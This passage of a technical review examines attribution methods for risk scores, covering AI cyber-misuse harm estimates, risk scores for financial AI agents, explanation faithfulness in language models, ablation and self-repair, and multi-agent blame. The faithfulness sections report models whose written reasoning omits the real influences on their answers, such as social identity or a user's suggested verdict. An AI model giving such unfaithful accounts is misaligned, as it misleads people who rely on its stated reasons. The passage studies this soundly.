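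Murray and colleagues also measured how much each factor's uncertainty adds to the uncertainty in the total. All four factors added similar amounts, so estimating any one of them precisely would still leave the total uncertain. These amounts are separate from how much each factor raised the harm, so a factor can contribute nothing to the increase and still be the one that experts most need to study.

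The nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (May 2025) focuses on the safeguards. A hypothetical developer hires people to try to get around its safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. That estimate goes into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the extra effort would discourage misuse and how much risk remains. The safeguards' contribution is the difference between the results with and without them. Because this is a single difference, it needs no rule for dividing it among factors.

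### A difference of two products

Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards once their models become dangerous enough, but they define "dangerous enough" in different ways. Anterola and colleagues try to put these thresholds on a common scale, the expected harm that AI adds each year. For each type of cyberattack, they write it as

added harm = (attempts × success probability × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

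This equation produces only a total. They describe it as attributing the change to the three factors "independently", but it has no rule for dividing the interaction that arises when AI changes more than one factor.

The problem arises in their own calculation, where AI changes both the number of attempts and the success probability. For ransomware attacks on large firms, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a success probability of 0.5, and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion a year. AI increases the number of attempts by 10% and raises the success probability to 0.6. They calculate the added harm as 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

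That calculation applies the higher probability only to the extra attempts. The equation, read literally, applies it to all 55,000, and the added harm is then $32 billion. The attribution changes even more than the total (all figures are in billions of dollars):

| | Higher probability for all attempts | Higher probability for extra attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm if only the attempts change | 10 | 10 |
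| Added harm if only the probability changes | 20 | 0 |
| Added harm if both change | 32 | 12 |
| Shapley value of the attempts | 11 | 11 |
| Shapley value of the probability | 21 | 1 |

The success probability can be the main cause of the increase or almost irrelevant to it, depending only on which attacks get the AI's help.

Anterola and colleagues say in an appendix that their probabilities with AI are for the extra attempts alone, and some of their numbers make sense only if read that way. For attacks on well-defended organisations with previously unknown software flaws, the success probability is 0.2 without AI and 0.01 with it. They reason that AI would tempt less skilled people to try such attacks and that most of them would fail. If 0.01 were used in the equation for every attempt, AI would seem to prevent almost $24 billion of harm a year. An equation with separate terms for the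 old and new attempts would avoid the confusion.

The probability of 0.6 is very uncertain. It comes from a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 out of 10 runs. An earlier evaluation had found 3 out of 10. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the same probability by multiplying the probabilities of individual steps from Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, which gives 0.084. They note the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

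If the success probability for the extra attempts is set to 0.084, the added harm for ransomware attacks on large firms falls from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The extra attempts then contribute $5.8 billion and the success probability contributes −$4.2 billion. Whether the success probability raises or lowers the harm therefore depends on which of two estimates from the same paper is used.

The added harm from all ten types of attack totals $67.9 billion a year, and about 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume attacks. But Anterola and colleagues started from an outside estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime and chose the figures for each type to add up to it. They therefore describe the large share of high-volume attacks as a modelling choice. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and this uncertainty alone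 gives a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion for the added harm.

Their only strong claim is that making a model of this kind publicly available would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. This conclusion holds across the whole interval and doesn't require an attribution, but it depends on their own guesses about how many attempts AI would add.

### Scores for AI agents

Other risk scores don't try to estimate harm in dollars or lives. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for AI agents in financial institutions. An agent here is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions by itself, such as placing trades. The score is

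score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools

Impact rates the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Tools is a weighted count of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool that only reads internal data counts as 0.5, and one that takes irreversible actions, such as wire transfers, counts as 5.

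Narayanan and Nagaraj score 17 simulated agents. AG-01, which executes trades, has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tools score of 13, so its score is 30 + 5.2 = 35.2. AG-10, which raises an alert when someone breaches a limit, has 7, 3 and 9.5, so its score is 12.6 + 3.8 = 16.4. Here are three ways to explain the difference of 18.8 points:

| Method | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
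| One factor raised from AG-10's value | 5.4 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 15.2 |
| One factor lowered from AG-01's value | 9.0 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Shapley value | 7.2 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 18.8 |

Only impact and autonomy interact, so tools get 1.4 in every row. Autonomy comes first with all three methods.

These numbers are exact for the formula, but Narayanan and Nagaraj chose its weights, including the 0.6, and don't compare the scores with any record of harm. The Shapley values also depend on how the levels are numbered. If the autonomy scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, with the same five descriptions, the Shapley value of impact would drop from 7.2 to 5.4 while that of autonomy stayed at 10.2, even though neither agent had changed.

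The factors also overlap. The top impact rating, 10, is for agents with direct write access to a trading or credit system and no human confirmation, so it already depends on the agent's tools and autonomy. Suppose the bank makes a person approve each of AG-01's trades. Lowering autonomy from 5 to 1 in the formula takes the score from 35.2 to 11.2. But the agent no longer fits the definition of an impact of 10, so leaving impact unchanged creates another impossible combination. If its impact is now 5, the rating for agents that make recommendations to a human decision-maker, the score is 8.2.

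A small contribution can still decide how strictly an institution supervises an agent. The score sorts agents into three tiers, and the middle tier starts at 15.2. AG-10's tools add only 3.8 points, but without them its score would be 12.6, in the lowest tier. This contradicts Narayanan and Nagaraj's claim to have proved that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. They show only that an agent can't leave the lowest tier on tools alone, because tools add at most 8 points. An agent with AG-10's impact and autonomy but no tools would move up a tier if given 13 tools that only read internal data.

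AURA, a 2025 framework, also combines ratings of an agent's risks into a single number, called a gamma score. A breakdown of that score would likewise need separate evidence that the ratings and the method of combining them track harm.

### When one release changes everything

A company releases an AI model as a whole, so one release can affect several factors, just as the single software update could change both exposure and alerts. In the models of Murray and colleagues, a better benchmark result can change all four factors at once. This is realistic, but it means that the factor contributions divide up the effect of a single event.

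The factors may also affect each other. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues say that more people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and that their model doesn't measure this link. Suppose a new AI model raises the success probability from 0.1 to 0.2, which attracts more attackers and raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150. Successful attacks rise from 10 to 30. The Shapley value attributes 12.5 of the extra 20 to the success probability and 7.5 to the attempts. But if better defences brought the probability back to 0.1 and the new attackers gave up, all 20 extra successful attacks would disappear. A defender who relied on the attribution would undervalue those defences by more than a third.

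### The case for writing the factors down

Murray and colleagues know that their numbers are weak and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They argue that the figures are still worth publishing because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. A claim that AI triples the number of attackers, for example, is easier to challenge than a claim that it "significantly" increases cyber risk.

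The threshold paper provides good evidence for this defence. Readers can see that 0.6 and 0.084 are conflicting estimates of the same probability because Anterola and colleagues printed both. Murray and colleagues also ran a small test of whether reviewers notice bad numbers, secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a security expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert, and he was checking estimates for attacks without AI, where there is more experience to draw on.

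They also argue that numerical models can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't move, something in the model needs fixing. This test works for a tenfold increase but not for a modest one. The $67.9 billion in the threshold paper is about 14% of its estimate for all cybercrime, and a change of that size would be hard to detect in a total that may be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even a clear failure would show only that the product of the factors was wrong, not which factor caused the error.

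Murray and colleagues suggest that their findings could still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. This defence is stronger for the factors than for the contributions, because the order of the contributions is no more reliable than their size if a narrower range or a different estimate can change a sign. Calculating the contributions separately for each expert and publishing the spread would be a simple improvement. If one expert attributes most of the increase to new attackers and another to a higher success probability, averaging their answers before calculating the contributions hides that disagreement.

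## Attribution when a language model gives the score or agents produce the outcome

The formulas for AI misuse were explicit, so anyone could recompute a score by multiplying its factors. Suppose the company instead gives each incident report to a language model and asks it to score the break-in risk from 0 to 100. The factors are now passages of text, there is no formula to read, and the same report may get 70 on one run and 55 on the next.

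An analyst can still measure a delta by editing the report and asking for a new score. Deleting the sentence about the intruder using a contractor's login compares the report with one that doesn't explain how the intruder logged in. Changing "contractor" to "employee" compares it with a specific alternative, so the two edits use different baselines and can give different deltas. Either edit can also fail to remove the information if it appears elsewhere in the report, for example because a later paragraph mentions the contractor's manager.

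### Why a random score needs repeated runs

Suppose a language model's scores for the same report have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs. The difference between one run with a passage and one without it has a typical error of 14 points. A passage that raises the score by 5 points on average would appear to lower it in more than a third of such comparisons. Averaging 50 runs of each version reduces the typical error to 2 points, and averaging 200 reduces it to 1.

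Models that choose an answer instead of a number have the same problem. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. An analyst who ran each version once would have about a 40% chance of seeing the same candidate win both times, and might then conclude that gender made no difference.

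Setting the model to give only its most probable answer removes the variation, but it also hides changes in probability that leave the same answer most probable. An edit that lowers an answer's probability from 95% to 55% would seem to have no effect.

### Stated reasons and measured effects

The explanations that came with the nursing answers cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages, but never their gender. It's easy to mistake an explanation like this for an attribution. Matton and colleagues test whether it works as one by giving each concept in a question two numbers. The first is the measured effect of editing the concept:

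effect = sum over the possible answers of p′ × ln(p′ / p)

where p is an answer's probability before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards. Swapping the genders has an effect of 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The second number is the share of explanations implying that the concept influenced the answer, which is 0 for gender. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts, so it is negative if the explanations tend to cite the concepts that matter least.

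In the main experiments, GPT-4o made the edits and checked what the explanations mentioned, and each version of a question got 50 responses. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined. The results for GPT-4o were:

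| Concept | Measured effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined", and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who asked for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity can't be the whole reason. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identities. Similarly, a sensitive word could change a language model's risk score while the model's explanation cites something else.

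The plain correlation in this table is −0.50. The published score is −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28, because three concepts are too few for a reliable correlation and the researchers therefore pool information across questions. They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. These are the overall scores, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
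|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to show that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, is the most faithful. Its higher score also isn't very reassuring, since its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but the explanations all left it out and mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

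Matton and colleagues note that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. It also measures only the size of an effect, so it doesn't show whether a concept made an answer more or less likely. For a numerical risk score, the difference between the average scores before and after the edit would be simpler and would show the direction of the effect.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also leave out influences on their verdicts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) tested two small models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, on judging whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved wrongly. In half of the prompts, the user added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The added sentence lowered agreement with human readers' verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and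 from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek.

Im and colleagues ran a keyword search on 500 responses from each model for acknowledgements of the user's suggestion. They found 4 for Gemma and 113 for DeepSeek, though such a search can miss some. Leaving out the suggestion is not always misleading, because many verdicts would have been the same without it. But someone who relied on Gemma's written reasoning would almost never learn that the user's opinion was a factor.

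### Removing a component of the network

Editing the text doesn't show which parts of the network produce the answer. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds its output to these lists, and a final step turns the totals into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate how much a layer's own output adds to a given token's logit, which is called the layer's direct effect.

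Ablation measures a component's total effect. The analyst replaces the component's output with zeros, its average, or its output on an unrelated text, then lets the later layers run as usual. Activation patching is more targeted. The analyst runs the model on two related texts and copies a component's output from one run into the other. In both methods, the replacement value is the baseline.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, even though the later layers also lose information that they would have used. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. When they ablated an attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late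 layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less.

In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 1 would therefore have a delta of only about 0.3. The delta correctly predicts the effect of removing the layer, but it understates what the layer did in the original run. This is a form of redundancy in which the backup becomes fully active only after the first layer is removed. Holding the later layers at their original outputs during the ablation prevents the compensation and gives the direct effect.

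Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. In their example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2 because other parts of the model make up for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. An analyst therefore can't correct for compensation by multiplying every delta by the same number.

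Part of this compensation is a side effect of the final step, which divides each token's list by its overall size. Removing a head often makes the list smaller, so dividing by the new size scales up everything that remains. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Suppose r is 1.02, the original logit is 15, and the removed head contributed 0.5. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the compensation. The rescaling also depends on the replacement value. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, r was above 1 in 91% of cases when the replacement came from unrelated text and in every case when the replacement was zero.

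### Comparing calculated shares with measured removals

Ablating components one at a time is slow, so a calculation that could predict the results would be useful. Im and colleagues tested whether integrated gradients could do this. They took a response to one of the anecdotes and ran the model on it twice, once with the user's suggestion in the prompt and once without. The response was the same both times, so any difference in the predicted probability of each next token came from the suggestion.

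They then trained a small add-on module to reproduce this difference. Halfway through the network, the module edits each token's list of numbers so that a model given one prompt makes predictions more like those it would make with the other. For DeepSeek, the edits closed 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of predictions. They used integrated gradients to divide this improvement among the edits. They also removed edits one at a time, reran the later layers, and measured how much of the improvement disappeared.

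For each response, they compared the two results for ten edits, the five with the largest calculated shares and five chosen at random. These are the median rank correlations with the measured effect of removal:

| Model | Integrated gradients | Size of the edit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

For both models, the calculated shares were a noticeably better guide than the size of the edit. They help in choosing which edits to examine but don't replace the measurements. Mixing the top five edits with five random ones makes a high correlation easier to get, because many of the random ones probably do very little. Perfect agreement would be surprising, because integrated gradients splits interactions among the edits, while removing edits one at a time does not.

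These edits come from the added module, so the results don't directly show how the original model works. Im and colleagues used the results to form a hypothesis about the original model. The largest shares were often at tokens with little meaning, such as line breaks and indentation, and at the question itself, so the researchers patched the original models' activations at these positions with those from the other prompt. This closed 16.2% of the gap for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens consistently closed less of the gap, by factors of about 2.3 to 8.1.

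Im and colleagues conclude that these positions carry a "substantial" part of the suggestion's influence. The positions do matter, but more than 80% of the gap remains after patching them. Some of this may be compensation, since unpatched tokens can still draw on the original prompt.

### Replacing one action in a run

An AI agent takes a sequence of actions, and several agents may act on each other's results. To measure what one action contributed, an analyst can replace it, rerun what follows, and compare the outcomes. The analyst must decide whether to keep the later actions from the log or let the agents choose again.

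Suppose two agents handle the company's invoices, and the company loses $50,000 to a fraudulent one. In the first case, the first agent pays the invoice. The second agent pays anything still outstanding at the end of the day, and finds nothing. In the second case, the first agent only marks the invoice as approved, and the second agent pays it because of that mark. Here is how much of the loss disappears if the analyst changes the first agent's action to "reject":

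| What the first agent did | Later action fixed | Second agent chooses again |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the invoice, which the second agent would otherwise have paid | $50,000 | $0 |
| Approved the invoice, so the second agent paid it | $0 | $50,000 |

In the first case, assume the second agent ignores the rejection and pays whatever is unpaid. Holding the later action fixed identifies the agent that sent the money. Letting the second agent choose again shows whether correcting the first action would have prevented the loss, which is probably what the company most wants to know.

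### Extreme events in simulated societies

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) keep the later actions fixed. They study three simulations in which language models play the participants. In the first, 10 agents decide how much to work and spend, and the risk is unstable inflation. In the second, 10 agents trade stock indices, and the risk is volatile prices. In the third, 20 agents post and react on a social network, and the risk is polarised beliefs. They used five language models and collected five runs of each simulation with each model, all ending in an extreme event.

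Every action in a run is a factor, and its baseline is a "safe" action chosen by experts, such as holding one's shares. To calculate the risk for a given set of actions, the researchers replay those actions, replace all the others with safe ones, and let prices, inflation or beliefs develop accordingly. They then estimate Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the actions.

An average run of the economic simulation has 338 actions, so 1,000 orders take about 338,000 simulations. Replaying the actions needs no new calls to a language model, whereas having the agents choose again at every step could take more than 100 million calls. But if one agent's sale prompts another to sell, the replay gives the first agent no credit for causing the second sale, because the second agent sells regardless.

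Tang and colleagues tested their scores by replacing the three or ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measuring how far the risk fell. They compared the result with four other ways of choosing actions, including random choice. Their method produced the largest fall in 24 of 30 comparisons. Replacing ten actions reduced the risk by 51% to 78% in the stock market and by 9% to 40% in the social network.

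The test slightly favors the scores, because it uses the same safe actions and the same replay that produced them. The published figures also seem to contain a copying error, since the stock market results for replacing three actions are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under each of the five methods. Substituting safe actions can also raise the risk in some contexts. In the economic simulation with Qwen-Plus, replacing the three highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32%, and replacing three random ones raised it by 86%.

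Two of the competing methods give a language model the table of actions and ask it to rate how much each one contributed to the risk. These ratings are the multi-agent version of a model's stated reason, and they did badly in the stock market setting, where choosing actions at random worked about as well. When the ten highest-rated actions were replaced, the change in risk ranged from a 5% fall to a 9% rise, depending on the model and prompt.

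According to Tang and colleagues, a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and close to 1 if a single agent out of many contributes everything. The average coefficients were 0.43 to 0.61 in the economy and the stock market, but 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. If 20 agents contributed 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 points, the coefficient would be 0.32, so the social network results support the claim only weakly.

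The two systems differed more clearly in when the risk built up. In the economy, most of it had typically built up long before the extreme event, with an average of between 46% and 79% of the run still to come. In the social network, it built up just before the event. A company would therefore have more time to intervene in a system like the economy.

### Splitting an effect between agents and the environment

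*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) lets the agents respond to a changed action, then measures how much of the effect came from their responses. In one example, an AI recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. The treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

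This is a causal counterfactual of the kind described earlier, in which everything after the changed action can respond. The researchers divide the effect of 0.82 into two parts:

- The part through the agents is 0.374, or 45.6%. To calculate it, they leave the original treatment in place but give the clinician and the AI the later actions they would have taken after the other treatment.
- The part through the patient's condition is the remaining 0.446, or 54.4%. It is what changing the treatment itself adds once the later actions have already changed.

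The second part differs from the effect of changing the treatment while the later actions stay as recorded. That effect and the part through the agents don't generally add up to the total, because they leave out the interaction between the treatment and the later actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the total completely by changing the later actions first and the treatment second. This fixed order assigns the whole interaction to the patient's condition.

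The order can greatly affect the parts. In the earlier example, the second agent would have paid the invoice anyway. If the bank rejects duplicate payments, changing the second agent's action first saves nothing, and then changing the first agent's action saves nothing either, so both parts are zero. In the opposite order, changing the first agent's action saves $50,000 and the second agent's response loses it again. The total effect is zero either way, but only the second order shows that the two agents' actions cancelled out.

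Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide among the agents the part of the total effect that passes through them. In the sepsis example, the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for 19.1%. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses might bear only the remaining 73.5% of the blame.

In 600 simulated treatments that had failed, they also found 8,728 alternative actions with an effect of at least 0.8. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley values always summed to the joint effect. The clinician's share shrank as the clinician became more likely to trust the AI, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation.

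A zero share can still mislead. In another experiment, a language model acts as a planner, telling two other agents which objects to deliver and where. The researchers forced one of these agents to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner then sent that agent to a different destination. The planner's share of the effect was zero because it can't change the environment directly, and the agent that followed the planner's new instruction got all the credit. Someone using these shares to decide which agent to fix would overlook the planner.

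### Letting the agents choose again

Other methods rerun the agents themselves. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces one agent's output with a very different but still valid one and lets the rest of the workflow continue. It then measures how much the final text changes and whether different agents become active. This captures responses that a replay would miss. However, it measures influence rather than risk, so rewording a harmless answer could count as a larger change than adding one dangerous instruction.

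*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) reviews several methods that replace a step and run the agent again from that point. One of them, CausalFlow, checks whether the new step turns a failed run into a successful one. Liu and Li point out that the text of a log is often not enough to restart a run. The analyst may also need a snapshot of the environment and the random seeds, and some actions are irreversible. If the agent has deleted a file or a website has changed, the rerun no longer starts from the same state.

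Even with a perfect snapshot, one successful rerun is weak evidence that the new step helped if the agent's behavior is random. Suppose a run restarted from the same point succeeds 40% of the time with the original step and 50% of the time with the new one. The step's effect is then 10 percentage points, but even with 50 reruns of each version, the typical error in estimating that effect would be about 10 points.

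## How an explanation is checked against the system

Suppose the company stops calculating its weekly score and buys one from a vendor, which sends an explanation with every score. How the company should check the explanation depends on how it plans to use it. The company cannot learn from the arithmetic alone how the model treats unusual weeks, and it cannot learn from either the arithmetic or the model whether acting on the explanation would prevent a break-in.

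### The calculation

The first step is to reproduce the score by running the recorded version of the formula on the recorded inputs. If the vendor reported 80 and the rerun gives 75, the log may be missing an exposed service, or the vendor may have changed a weight. Studying the contributions is of little use until someone has explained the 5-point difference. If a language model gives the score, one can only check whether the reported number is typical of repeated runs.

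The next check is whether the contributions add up to the difference between the score and its baseline. This catches forgotten factors and mixed-up baselines, but unjustified contributions can easily pass. In the annual estimate of break-in costs, the deltas from last year were 2, 4 and 1, which total 7 instead of 16. Multiplying each by 16/7 gives 4.57, 9.14 and 2.29, which add up to 16, but the only reason for this rescaling is to get the right total. Attributing all 16 to the success probability would also pass.

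Some methods automatically pass a check of whether the contributions add up to the right total. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues designed the networks that predicted the contributions so that the totals would always be right, even when the networks ranked the wrong feature first.

A better test is to write down what the explanation implies about an untried input, then run the model on it. The input should be one for which a wrong explanation would lead to a different prediction. For example, the security officer who swapped the two contributions would still correctly predict a score of 50 if both factors were reset to their baseline values, so only resetting one of them would expose the mistake. Similarly, distinguishing a formula that uses alerts from one that uses tickets requires data from a week in which the two counts differ.

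It also helps to agree in advance on what the explanation predicts. The two deltas printed next to a Shapley value each predict the result of a single change, which takes one run to check. The Shapley value itself usually doesn't predict the result of any single change.

### Removing factors from the model

Large models have too many inputs to test every prediction, so researchers usually test the ranking of the factors. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the standard deletion and insertion tests in 2018. In a deletion test, the analyst replaces factors with baseline values one at a time, largest contribution first, and the output should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the analyst starts from the baseline and restores the factors in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises each test by the area under the curve of outputs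 and compares it with the area for a random order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, so a higher result is better.

Here are both tests for the company's score of 80, with the earlier week of 1 alert and an exposure of 2 as the baseline. The areas are divided by the number of steps:

| Order | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area | Difference |
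|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts first | 80, 60, 50 | 62.5 | 50, 70, 80 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Exposure first | 80, 70, 50 | 67.5 | 50, 60, 80 | 62.5 | −5 |

The officer's version puts exposure first, so it fails. The main advantage of these tests is that they don't require knowing the right answer in advance. But they use only the order of the factors, so contributions of 29 and 1 would score as well as the correct 20 and 10.

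The result also depends on the replacement values. If the baseline is instead the week with 2 alerts and no exposure, the two rows swap and the officer's order gets +5. A low result is therefore hard to interpret unless the test and the explanation use the same baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison of six attribution methods whose ranking changed with the baseline.

A method can also do well simply because it resembles the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) runs these tests on language models by removing 5% of the tokens at each step. One method it compares sets features to zero and measures how the prediction changes. In theory, no other method should beat this one if the test also measures changes in the predicted probability. This method is therefore the right choice for someone who cares about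 the effect of zeroing, but a good result on the test doesn't show that it is best for other purposes.

In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, variants that concentrate the credit on a few factors did better on insertion tests, while variants whose contributions change little when the inputs change slightly did better on deletion tests. Someone who ran only one of the tests might choose a different variant depending on which one they ran. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the baseline of zeros had the best score, 0.11, and the baseline of averages scored 0.19. That difference is small given the standard errors of 0.08 and 0.13.

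A more basic problem is that deletion creates inputs that never occur. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaces deleted features with random draws from a bell curve, which is odd because the paper faults SHAP for not keeping to the distribution of the data. *Back to the Baseline* reports an objection by Hooker and colleagues that if a model does badly on such inputs, one can't tell whether the cause is the loss of needed information or the inputs being unlike anything in the training data.

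An analyst can check a ranking of factors by removing the top-ranked factor from every training record, training a new model, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. If accuracy falls no more than it would after removing a random factor, the ranking fails the check.

However, retraining can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose the vendor's formula is 30 + 10 × alerts, and the number of tickets always equals the number of alerts. Without alerts in the records, training would produce 30 + 10 × tickets, which is just as accurate, so alerts would appear not to matter even though the original formula used nothing else. Retraining shows whether a factor carries information that the other factors lack, which depends on the records more than on the model. Removing correlated factors as a group fixes this problem,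 but each removal still requires training a new model.

### Random weights and planted answers

Another check is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes a common version, in which the analyst adds random noise to the model's layers and explains the same input again. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the model learned. For example, a method that credits each factor for its distance from the average, regardless of the weight the model gives it, would produce the same contributions for any model.

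Passing this check means very little. A method that prints random numbers would pass, because its list changes every time. The officer's mistaken explanation would also pass if the officer calculated the contributions correctly before swapping them.

Ideally, we would check an explanation against one known to be correct. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which deals with methods that highlight parts of an image, explains why ordinary data don't provide one. A model that recognises a bird may have relied on the background, so the outline of the bird isn't necessarily the right explanation. The paper therefore uses artificial images of circles, squares and triangles placed on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes have no connection to the shapes, so highlighting them counts as an error.

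This still assumes something about what the model learned. A model might identify a triangle by a single corner, and an explanation that highlighted only that corner would score lower even though it was accurate. The Bank of England staff's simulation had a similar weakness. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by using hand-built models, so the correct attributions for the model itself are known. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) chose models that are sums of separate terms, calculated the true contributions from those terms, and tested whether methods such as LIME and SHAP recover them. For neural networks, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes translating a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that the network runs exactly that program.

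Testing explanation methods on a plain sum is mainly useful for ruling methods out, since one that can't explain a sum is unlikely to do better on a fraud model. A method that passes may still fail on larger models.

Researchers can also plant faults in the training data. In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a controller's bad behaviour to the examples it had learned from, so their factors are training examples instead of inputs. They trained neural networks to imitate 100 expert demonstrations of tasks such as balancing a pole or regulating a building's temperature. They made 5% to 20% of the demonstrations faulty and measured the chance that their method ranked a faulty demonstration above a sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

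The new method beat the standard one in 18 of 24 comparisons, tied in 2 and lost in 4. On the temperature task with 10% of the demonstrations faulty, it scored 0.92 and the standard method scored 0.50. But in at least one of its 18 wins, the new method barely beat random ranking. On the pole task with 5% faulty demonstrations, it scored 0.45 and random ranking scored 0.43. The standard method scored only 0.07 because it ranked nearly all the faulty demonstrations below the sound ones. Li and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, and some of the results for a flying drone varied greatly between runs.

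### Necessity and sufficiency

To find which change would have produced a different result, an analyst can make a change and then test whether every part of it was needed (necessity) and whether it still changes the result when other things vary (sufficiency). A ranking of factors doesn't identify such a change.

*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) checks explanations against three vehicle simulations: an automatic transmission, a cruise control system that keeps its distance from the car in front, and a line of five cars. A test feeds in signals such as throttle and brake, and fails if the vehicle breaks a requirement. For each of 402 failing tests, the paper's tool looks for a change in the signals that would make the test pass.

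The tool first trains a machine-learning model on past tests and uses it to search for promising changes. The simulator then runs each proposed change, which also tests predictions made in advance. The two kinds of model averaged 90% and 92% accuracy in classifying tests, but as few as 46% of the proposed repairs worked. This is probably because a search for inputs that the model predicts will pass also finds inputs that it misclassifies.

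Ghazal and colleagues put the repairs that worked through two further tests:

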